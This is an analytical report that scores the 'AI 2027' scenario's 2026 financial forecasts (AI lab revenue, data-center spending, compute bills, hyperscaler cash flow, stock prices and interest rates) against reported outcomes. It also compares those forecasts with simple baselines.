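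Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion between September 2025 and May 2026, causing very large losses on its convertible bonds. In 2025, these losses already made up roughly $34 billion of its net loss of nearly $42 billion, according to Business Today. Its operating loss, which excludes them, was a little over $8 billion. Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, of about $559 million before share-based pay. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2025, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion.

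Anthropic does have real costs that could threaten its growth. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, and $5 billion of that came from buying computing hardware at prices inflated by high demand, according to the market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). But the net loss mostly reflects how fast the valuation rose, so operating results and cash spending are better evidence of whether customers can pay for an AI company's compute, as OpenBrain's do.

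## Scoring the capital spending forecasts

Dean forecast that the world would spend $400 billion on AI data centers in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had about $410 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The 2025 figures are close but not directly comparable, because Dean's forecast covers AI data centers worldwide, while the reported total covers four companies and includes things like Amazon's warehouses.

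### What the four companies spent

The 2026 plans come from the companies' third-quarter results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in late October that he still expected the company to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*). Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion (Meta, 2026), and Microsoft about $170 billion (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

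Alphabet and Microsoft still have to spend faster to meet those plans. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from a record $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion from January to September, including $45.2 billion in the third quarter. It had expected to spend about $50 billion that quarter, but some outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. If both companies only repeat their third-quarter spending, they will finish about $23 billion short of their plans, which is 3% of the four-company total and too little to affect the score.

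### From total spending to AI data centers

The reported total needs several adjustments before it can be compared with Dean's forecast. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt at this. It starts from analysts' forecast of $794 billion in hyperscaler spending for 2026 and arrives at about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide.

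| Adjustment | Effect on the reported total | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Spending unrelated to AI | Lowers it | Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites as well as warehouses |
| Companies left out | Raises it | Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI, Chinese companies and many smaller ones |
| Leases | Either way | A company that leases a data center and the company that owns it may both count it |
| Rented computing power | Raises it | Alphabet rents extra capacity from other cloud companies, so the spending appears in their accounts |
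| Fiscal years | Raises it, if the source used Microsoft's fiscal 2026 | Microsoft's year starts in July, so half of its fiscal 2026 fell in 2025 |

The companies also treat leases differently. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat like a purchase on credit. Microsoft's headline figure includes the assets it acquires this way, while Meta's includes only the lease debt it repays each quarter. A new lease can therefore add billions of dollars to Microsoft's reported capital spending in a quarter when the company pays little cash for it.

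To remove non-AI spending, the table applies Dean's estimates of each company's 2025 AI-server share to the 2026 plans. It uses the middle of the range for Alphabet and Meta.

| Company | Planned spending in 2026 | Dean's AI-server share | Spending on AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 48% | $106 billion |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 58% | $116 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 70% | $119 billion |
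| Meta | $140 billion | 54% | $76 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | 57% | About $416 billion |

Dean's 2025 percentages for the AI share of capital spending look reasonable for 2026 where company figures are available to check them. Alphabet plans to spend about 60% of its budget on servers, according to S&P Global (2026). About 75% of Microsoft's third-quarter spending went to short-lived assets, mostly processors, up from about 66% in the three quarters before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Both figures include some ordinary servers, so they are upper limits on the AI share. If the AI share is still rising, Dean's percentages could be too low for 2026.

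The same method works for 2025. Amazon's $128 billion and the $72 billion that Meta reported leave about $210 billion for Alphabet and Microsoft. Depending on the split between those two, the four companies spent $222 billion to $247 billion on AI servers, whereas Dean had expected $183 billion. His 70% share for Microsoft was probably too high for that year, but using 50% still gives a total of $205 billion to $222 billion, which is above his forecast. He had worked from the $320 billion that the companies had announced by early 2025, and they spent 28% more.

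### The result for 2025 and 2026

The $416 billion covers only servers at four companies. Dean suggests in a note that about 80% of spending on AI infrastructure goes to chips. Dividing the $416 billion by 0.8 gives about $520 billion for the four companies' AI data centers in 2026, including buildings, power and cooling. The same calculation on his 2025 forecast gives the four companies $229 billion of the $400 billion spent worldwide, leaving $171 billion for everyone else.

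The low estimate for 2026 assumes that everyone else spent $171 billion again, for a world total of about $690 billion. If everyone else increased spending as fast as the four companies did, the total is about $910 billion. The high estimate is Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion. Its economists got similar totals from two other methods, one based on the profits of companies that supply the buildout and one based on government investment and trade statistics. Their figure probably includes some spending that Dean's excludes, such as new factories at Korean memory-chip makers, and they warn that it may count some leased equipment twice.

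The high estimate for 2025, about $510 billion, assumes that the rest of the world beat Dean's forecast by as much as the four companies did. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, with about $800 billion of it coming before 2026, compared with $780 billion in Dean's figures for 2023 to 2025. Subtracting Dean's $380 billion for 2023 and 2024 from Goldman's $800 billion gives a lower estimate of about $420 billion for 2025.

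| Year | Dean's forecast | Estimated outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $400 billion | $420 billion to $510 billion | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 2026 | $600 billion | $690 billion to $1 trillion | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The pace multipliers start from Dean's estimate of $270 billion for 2024. The 2025 forecast was about right or somewhat low, and the 2026 forecast was too low on every reasonable reading. Spending is further ahead of the scenario than OpenAI's revenue or any company's valuation. Only Anthropic's revenue is ahead by a similar amount.

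The extra spending is consistent with Dean's prediction that supply would limit chip production, because companies may pay more for each chip when chips are scarce. Epoch AI found that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending probably went to higher prices rather than more computing power.

### Commitments and running totals

Commitments to future spending are easy to confuse with yearly spending, but they are much larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, by a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That is three times Dean's forecast for 2027, but it includes leases of up to 30 years, energy contracts and some items unrelated to AI. Much of it will never be capital spending, since companies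 book electricity as a running cost.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of these commitments, extending past 2031. If all of it were due between 2027 and 2031, payments would average $216 billion a year, only slightly more than Alphabet's 2026 capital spending. The true average is lower because some payments come later. The total therefore doesn't show that Alphabet's spending will speed up, although the company has separately told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027.

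Commitments also overlap. Some of the $895 billion that Anthropic has promised its suppliers will pay for data centers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already committed to build and fill with chips, so adding Anthropic's commitments to theirs would count those data centers twice.

Goldman Sachs' $1.8 trillion is a running total, like the $1 trillion of AI compute in use that the *AI 2027* dashboard forecasts for late 2026. But Goldman Sachs counts money as soon as a company invests it, while the dashboard counts only equipment that is running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 60% to 80% of the AI computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 was operating. The same share of $1.8 trillion would be $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so the dashboard's forecast has probably come true, or will by the end of the year. The share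 could be lower in 2026, because faster spending leaves more equipment waiting for buildings and power.

### Aschenbrenner's investment forecast

Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The estimates above for 2026 range from $690 billion to $1 trillion. The upper end is the better comparison for his forecast because "AI investment" is a broad category, like the one Goldman Sachs used.

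He expected investment to double between 2026 and 2027, so $690 billion would be about six months ahead of his schedule and $1 trillion a full year ahead. Counting from 2024, when he published the forecast, the pace multiplier is 1.2 to 1.5. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9% of the world economy in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, which implies roughly $1.4 trillion or more. If Goldman Sachs is right, both his forecast and Dean's for 2027 will be too low.

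Investment came earlier than Aschenbrenner expected and revenue came later, so his description of the boom as "investment-led" has proved more accurate than his numbers. Companies spent about twice what he expected in 2026, before any of them had earned the revenue he thought would justify it.

### The leading company's compute bill

Dean expected OpenBrain to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

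| Company and year | Compute spending | OpenBrain | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | $40 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 2026 (estimate) | $21 billion to $28 billion | $40 billion | 0.7 to 0.8 |

The multipliers start from Dean's 2024 figure of $6 billion. OpenAI's reported bill is well above the lower bills in his section on how companies use compute. It also excludes the computing power that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI estimates that including it would raise the total compute behind OpenAI's models by about a quarter.

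The $50 billion is still a plan, and OpenAI's sales have since fallen short of its targets. But OpenAI would have to spend a fifth less than planned to end up below Dean's forecast.

Anthropic is the leading company by revenue, but its compute bill is much smaller than OpenAI's. In 2025 it was roughly $7 billion, just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's report that its bill doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. If it kept spending at the second-quarter rate, it would spend $21 billion in 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to rent data-center capacity from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Half a year at the maximum rate would add $7.5 billion, bringing the total to about $28 billion.

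This range could be too low, because Anthropic needed more compute as its sales grew in the second half and paid inflated prices for some of its hardware. But to reach OpenBrain's $40 billion, it would have had to spend $31 billion in the second half, three and a half times as much as in the first.

Choosing a different leading company therefore reverses the result. OpenBrain leads in both revenue and compute, while in 2026 Anthropic had the most revenue and OpenAI probably had the larger compute bill. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, so investors must cover at least $15 billion of its compute bill, before any staff costs. Anthropic's estimated compute bill is around half of its gross sales, so Dean's assumption that customers would pay for most of the chips fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI.

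### How the companies pay for the buildout

The hyperscalers own most of the data centers, and until recently they could pay for them with money from their other businesses. Free cash flow, the usual measure of this, is the cash that a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
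|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | – | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |

Three of the four companies now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in as cash. Meta's capital spending was 62% of its operating cash flow in 2025 and 106% in the third quarter of 2026. The share was 121% at Alphabet, and 125% at Amazon over the 12 months. Amazon's free cash flow was still positive a year earlier, at $14.8 billion. Amazon (2026) attributes most of the rise in its spending to AI.

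Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was a little worse than usual because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and stocked up on the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Without the fine, the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion. But it was the second negative quarter in a row, and analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the September 2027 quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

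Alphabet raised far more money than it needed to cover the gap. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, and it ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Meta ended September with $82.5 billion, about as much as the $83.7 billion of long-term debt it reported for June. In January 2027 Meta will create a class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI while Mark Zuckerberg keeps control.

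Microsoft is the exception. Its free cash flow fell 28% from a year earlier but stayed positive, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects it to remain positive. The company has also leased some of its equipment, which spreads the cash payments over several years.

Neither Dean's forecast nor Aschenbrenner's required the hyperscalers to fund everything from their own cash. But the buildout now depends more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds before a data center is finished.

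### Whether the spending can continue

The simplest reason for doubt is that the shortfalls are growing while the companies plan to spend more. Lenders have noticed this. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record in October, and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, came under financial stress, according to CNA. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030.

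Epoch AI makes a different argument, about growth rather than the current level. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Together they had 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world's supply, they would have around 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks the world could afford this only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

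The companies reply that they have more customers than they can serve. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy says customers are quickly taking up the new capacity, and he expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google's cloud sales doubled to $30.7 billion, although that includes chips sold to other companies. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports 48% growth at Azure and $677 billion in signed contracts that the company has yet to fulfill. This backlog grew 73% in a year and is about four times what Microsoft plans to spend in 2026.

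Despite strong demand, it is still unclear whether the spending will pay off. The three clouds' combined sales rose about 56% in a year, from $71 billion to $110 billion a quarter, while the four companies' capital spending is set to rise by more than three-quarters in 2026. Sales should lag behind spending because data centers take time to build and fill, so the gap isn't alarming yet, but it would be if cloud growth slowed before spending did.

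Backlogs are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the customers are AI companies that depend on investors' money. Amazon's new cloud contracts include one with OpenAI, whose expected 2026 revenue doesn't cover its planned compute bill. Anthropic's commitments are about 17 times its likely 2026 sales. It can meet them if its sales keep multiplying, but a supplier that counts them as secure future income is relying on the same growth as Anthropic's shareholders.

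Goldman Sachs is less worried about whether economies can afford the buildout. It expects AI investment inside the United States to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and says earlier buildouts of general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5%. Epoch AI's higher figure for 2026, 3%, is worldwide spending divided by US GDP, so the two aren't directly comparable. Goldman Sachs' economists also track indicators that could give early warning of a slowdown, such as chip-equipment imports in Taiwan and South Korea and the price of renting AI chips. In August all of these were near their highest levels since 2022.

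Goldman Sachs' forecast doesn't resolve Epoch AI's objection, however. It projects that worldwide AI investment will rise only from 1.3% of the world economy in 2027 to 1.4% in 2028. Companies could probably afford that, but it is far short of the yearly doubling that Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth would eventually need. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027, before this limit would matter much. If that happened a few years later, computing power would by then be growing more slowly than the scenario assumes.

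## Scoring the stock market forecast

The stock market forecast is the clearest miss among the scenario's financial predictions for 2026. In *AI 2027*, the market rises 30% that year, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have best integrated AI assistants. On December 4, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies weighted by market value, was up only 6.6% for the year, and Nvidia was down by about a quarter. The market fell short of the forecast even though revenue and data-center spending had both exceeded the scenario's figures by then.

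### What the market did

The scenario doesn't name an index. The S&P 500 is the natural choice because it covers most of the value of US shares and is what investors usually mean by "the market". The Nasdaq composite covers the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange and leans heavily toward technology, so the forecast should score better against it. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026) gives the index changes for the year so far.

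| Measure | 2025 | 2026, to December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +16% | +6.6% |
| Nasdaq composite | +20% | +4.1% |
| Dow Jones (30 large companies) | +13% | +5.6% |
| Russell 2000 (small companies) | +11% | +11.7% |
| Nvidia | +39% | About −26% |

The Nvidia figure is an estimate. The shares ended 2025 at about $186.50 and closed at $150.57 on December 3, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing*. With an hour of trading left the next day, they were down another 8.1%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

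So far, the market has risen much less than forecast, whichever index is used. Including dividends would add only about a percentage point, and even the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, rose less than half as much as the scenario's market. The S&P 500 would have to climb 22% by the end of December to finish the year up 30%. The forecast was bold to begin with, since the index has gained at least 30% in only three of the past sixty calendar years (1975, 1995 and 1997).

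The market did come closer in the autumn. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that the S&P 500 closed at 6,910, 11.6% below its October 6 record. That implies a record of about 7,800, a gain of 14% for the year. At the low close, in the third week of November, the gain was only 1%.

If the forecast 30% gain is spread evenly over the year, the S&P 500 scores 0.66 at the October record and 0.26 on December 4 on the pace multiplier used for revenue and valuation. The multiplier is a poor fit for share prices because the score depends heavily on the day chosen. Revenue seldom shrinks, but the market lost most of a year's gains in six weeks.

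### Who led the market

Nvidia's stock did the opposite of what the scenario describes. At the end of November, it was by far the worst performer of 2026 among the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant technology companies that includes Apple, Amazon and Microsoft (dpa-AFX, 2026, *AKTIE IM FOKUS*). Weak sales don't explain this, since Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

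Some of the fall was particular to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Senators then questioned him about Nvidia chips smuggled into China. But the shares would have missed the forecast even without the scandal. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that on December 1 they were about 34% below their October record, which implies that even at the record they were up only around 25% for the year.

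OpenBrain's part is harder to judge because Anthropic went public only in November and OpenAI is still private, so the indexes missed nearly all of their rise in value. Together they gained somewhat under $3 trillion. The S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $60 trillion in January, so counting the two would have added about five percentage points to the market's rise. This slightly overstates the effect, since the share prices of Amazon and Alphabet already reflect the stakes they own.

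There is no agreed list of the companies that integrated AI best. Only two of the Magnificent Seven were beating the S&P 500 in early December, according to finanzen.at's *Only Two "Magnificent Seven" Stocks Are Beating the S&P 500 This Year* (2026). They are presumably Amazon and Apple, which dpa-AFX names as the clear winners. Amazon plausibly fits the scenario's description, but Apple has spent far less on AI than the others. The best performer in the index was the drugmaker Moderna, which rose more than 600%, mainly because of trial results for a cancer vaccine, according to Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026). The index's other winners include makers of kitchen appliances and plastic clogs.

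The claim about leadership looked more accurate before October. Fakti.bg reports that chip shares as a group doubled before losing 43%, and that the memory-chip maker Micron almost quadrupled in three months before losing more than half its value. AI suppliers led the market for part of the year, though Nvidia wasn't the strongest of them.

### The sell-offs of 2026

Investors' first worry of the year was that AI would be good enough to take business from existing companies. On February 12 the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as they sold shares in companies that seemed at risk, Fortune (2026) reported. AppLovin, an advertising software company, lost almost a fifth of its value that day despite reporting higher profits than analysts expected.

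Ten days later, CitriniResearch, a little-known investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is down 38% from its peak. AI agents have replaced many office workers, who then spend less, which pushes companies to cut costs by buying more AI. The firm described it as a scenario, not a prediction.

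The S&P 500 fell 1% the next day, February 23. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the drop might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The memo's effect is clearest in individual companies. DoorDash and American Express, which the story prominently showed being harmed, each fell more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. But IBM's 13% drop followed Anthropic's announcement that Claude could help modernize COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM machines. President Trump had also raised tariffs, which WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) gives as a cause of the day's fall. The damage to the whole market was small. The S&P 500 lost less over all of February than it did on that one day, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026).

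In the autumn, investors worried instead that AI wouldn't earn enough. On October 8, after the news of OpenAI's lower revenue figure, Nvidia fell 3%, Oracle almost 6% and CoreWeave nearly 8%, according to Hammer's *Nvidia, Oracle, CoreWeave*. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, called the reaction overblown in Asianet Newsable's *Chip, Cloud Stocks Edge Up Overnight After OpenAI’s $50B Revenue Figure*. He was right that OpenAI had lost no sales. But he saw no reason why its revenue figure couldn't reach $70 billion to $90 billion by the end of the year, and two months later it was still $50 billion, so the investors who sold have been closer to right so far.

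Investors next worried about debt. Many companies that rent out AI chips borrow to buy them, and higher interest rates make that borrowing more expensive. On October 14, after high inflation figures made a second Federal Reserve rate increase more likely, CoreWeave's shares fell 9.5% and its competitor Nebius's fell 15.1%, according to CNA's *AI infrastructure firms slump as US rate hike bets rise*. The cost of insuring Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt reached record highs. On October 16, the Nasdaq was down 2.4% in afternoon trading over the same worry, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026).

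The largest falls came in November. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on November 5, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, because investors feared a political backlash against data centers. Huang resigned a week later. In the week that Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since 2020, according to Croucher, but Fakti.bg puts the fall at 5.3%. The market then had its best week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). On December 4, news that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets helped erase the following week's gains.

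AI wasn't the only influence on the stock market. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and oil prices had swung widely since the war with Iran began in February. Either could have held share prices down in a year without an AI boom.

### How AI can lower share prices

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect the company to make and on how much they will pay today for those profits. AI can reduce both, even if it improves as fast as the scenario predicts.

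Software companies show how profits can fall. Many of them charge for each employee who uses the product. CitriniResearch imagines large clients cutting 15% of their staff and cancelling 15% of their licenses. It also imagines a client getting a 30% discount because it could replace the software with something built by AI. Clients can bargain harder as AI improves. Suppose a software company with $100 million in sales and $75 million in costs faces both the cancellations and the discount. Its sales fall to about $60 million (0.85 × 0.70 × 100), and its $25 million profit becomes a $15 million loss unless it cuts its own staff.

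The savings go to the clients, to the AI companies and eventually to consumers through lower prices. But competition may keep the clients' gains from lasting, and in 2026 the largest gains went to two AI companies whose shares the public couldn't buy for most of the year. A stock index can therefore include most of the companies that lose from AI but leave out some of those that gain the most.

Nvidia is exposed differently because its sales are other companies' capital spending. On September 14 its stock fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Investors were distinguishing companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it.

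Investors may also pay less for the same profits. On December 1 the S&P 500 was valued at about 17 times its companies' expected yearly earnings, the lowest since 2023 and down from around 22 times at the start of the year. The index was up 8% by then, so expected earnings must have risen by roughly 40%. If investors had kept paying 22 times earnings, the market would have risen more than the 30% forecast. The scenario's error was therefore mainly in how investors would value profits, and much less in the profits themselves.

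One reason for the lower price is that people who finance a successful technology can still lose their money. Croucher reports a European Central Bank warning that a debt-fueled AI boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. He compares it with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when many network builders went bankrupt although demand eventually caught up with their capacity.

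### Profits from stakes in AI labs

Part of the increase in big technology firms' reported profits came from marking up their stakes in AI labs, not from selling anything.

If a cloud company owns 10% of an AI lab and new investors raise the lab's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion, the company's stake rises from $38 billion to $96.5 billion. The company adds the $58.5 billion difference to its profit without receiving any cash. Amazon's second-quarter markup on Anthropic was a gain of this kind. Microsoft accounts for its larger stake in OpenAI differently, by recording a share of OpenAI's losses.

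Anthropic's listing makes these profits more volatile because shareholders now have a market price to use at the end of each quarter. For an investor with 10% of Anthropic, each $10 change in the share price is worth about $18 billion. The price moved by about $50 in the two weeks to December 4, so its level on December 31 could greatly affect the fourth-quarter profits of Anthropic's biggest shareholders.

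Analysts usually exclude such gains from expected earnings, so the gains probably don't explain much of the 40% rise, but they make headline profits a bad guide to whether AI is paying for itself.

### What investment implies about profits

Share prices reflect beliefs about AI, interest rates, politics and much else. Economists have tried to isolate the beliefs about AI by looking at other decisions people make with their own money.

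*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected growth from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. That spending was $155 billion in 2022, and the paper estimates it at $1.09 trillion for 2027, about seven times as much. The companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match, so if their managers are acting sensibly, the size of the investment shows how much growth they expect. The paper assumes that the last dollar invested only just breaks even, which keeps the growth estimate conservative.

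Wachter and Wachter's model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. AI companies want equipment in proportion to their productivity, so when productivity rises, investment must temporarily rise by much more. For example, a company with $100 million of data centers that replaces a fifth of them each year normally invests $20 million. To double its data centers within a year, it must invest $120 million, six times as much. Wachter and Wachter work backward from planned spending, include added costs for building quickly, and conclude that the spending makes sense if AI-sector productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7.

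That single jump would add a total of about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 points to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks AI can do, not on company spending.

Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of two years, so there is a one-in-four chance of no further jump and the same chance of two. Total extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy from 8% to 39%. The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the most extreme case, so the top of the range isn't very precise.

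The forecast uses stock prices for the years after 2030. Wachter and Wachter estimate that market valuations imply about a 4% chance each year of another jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7. That averages out to nearly 7% growth a year, which matches their figure for expected long-run growth, but the growth would come in rare bursts. Valuations have dropped since they published the paper in June, so the same method would presumably give a lower chance now.

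The method measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In 1999, it would have shown that telecom companies expected a productivity boom large enough to justify their networks, shortly before many of them failed. Companies may also spend for fear of falling behind a competitor, even if they doubt the industry as a whole will earn its money back. The 2027 figure is the paper's own estimate, since no company had given formal guidance for that year.

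In the model, shares could also disappoint in an AI boom because the future becomes so uncertain. Investors demand about 3 percentage points more return from shares than before, on top of a half-point rise in the return on safe assets. Share prices therefore rise only if investors expect annual profit growth to be more than about 3.5 points higher, indefinitely.

### What interest rates imply

Bonds offer a simpler test, at least in theory. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. In the standard formula,

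real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1% and the aversion term is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. The three economists checked the link with data from many countries, using surveys of expected inflation to calculate real rates. They found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect more growth. When they first made the argument in early 2023, long-term rates were low, and they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

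In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect a faster takeoff, yields should have risen. On average they fell, especially on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi read this as a sign that investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or vast abundance, had become less likely.

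The result depends on a small number of releases, and other economic news in the following weeks could also have moved yields. Investors had expected most of the models in some form, so a yield can fall because a good model was less impressive than they had hoped. The data also ends before the coding agents that produced most of the revenue growth in 2026.

Yields are much higher now, but still far below what the formula gives for a takeoff. The ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.01% on December 4. US consumers expected inflation of 3.5% over the next year, according to the Associated Press. If inflation stayed at that rate for a decade, the real yield would be about 1.5%. If it fell to 2%, the real yield would be about 3%. Those rates are consistent with ordinary growth, and the Federal Reserve's efforts to lower inflation are enough to explain the rise.

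Wachter and Wachter's model weakens this evidence, however. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point, because people facing such an uncertain future also want more safe savings. An investor who expected a catastrophe would also have little to gain from betting on it, since there would be no time to spend the winnings. Low real rates are therefore evidence against a widespread belief that explosive growth is certain and imminent, but much weaker evidence on whether investors see a modest chance of it.

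## Comparing the scenarios with other forecasts

*AI 2027* earns credit for its revenue and spending figures to the extent that they were closer to the outcome than a baseline, meaning a simple or rival forecast of the same quantity made at about the same time. This comparison matters because some correct forecasts take little skill. For example, anyone could have predicted in April 2025 that OpenAI's sales would keep growing quickly, since they had nearly quadrupled in 2024.

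Money that grows by percentages calls for errors in logarithms, as in the pace multiplier:

skill = 1 − |ln(forecast / outcome)| / |ln(baseline / outcome)|

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. If the outcome is $20 billion, the baseline $10 billion and the forecast $16 billion, the baseline's error is 0.69, the forecast's error is 0.22, and the skill is 0.68.

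### Last year's growth repeated

The naive baseline assumes that growth continues at last year's rate. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) gives OpenAI's run rate in December 2023 as $1.6 billion, and Epoch AI puts it at around $5.5 billion a year later, 3.4 times as high. For calendar-year sales, FutureSearch gives $1 billion in 2023 and $3.7 billion in 2024. The table repeats those growth rates for two years, a projection someone could have made when *AI 2027* came out.

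| Quantity | Growth repeated | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $19 billion | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| Run rate, end of 2026 | $65 billion | $55 billion | OpenAI $50 billion (November), Anthropic $81 billion (October) |
| Sales in 2025 | $13.7 billion | $14 billion | $13 billion |
| Sales in 2026 | $51 billion | $35 billion or $45 billion | OpenAI about $35 billion, Anthropic about $53 billion |

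The 2025 results are a tie because both forecasts were within about 10% of the outcome. The scenario's run rate has a skill of −0.9 only because the baseline was almost exactly right, which makes any small error look large by comparison.

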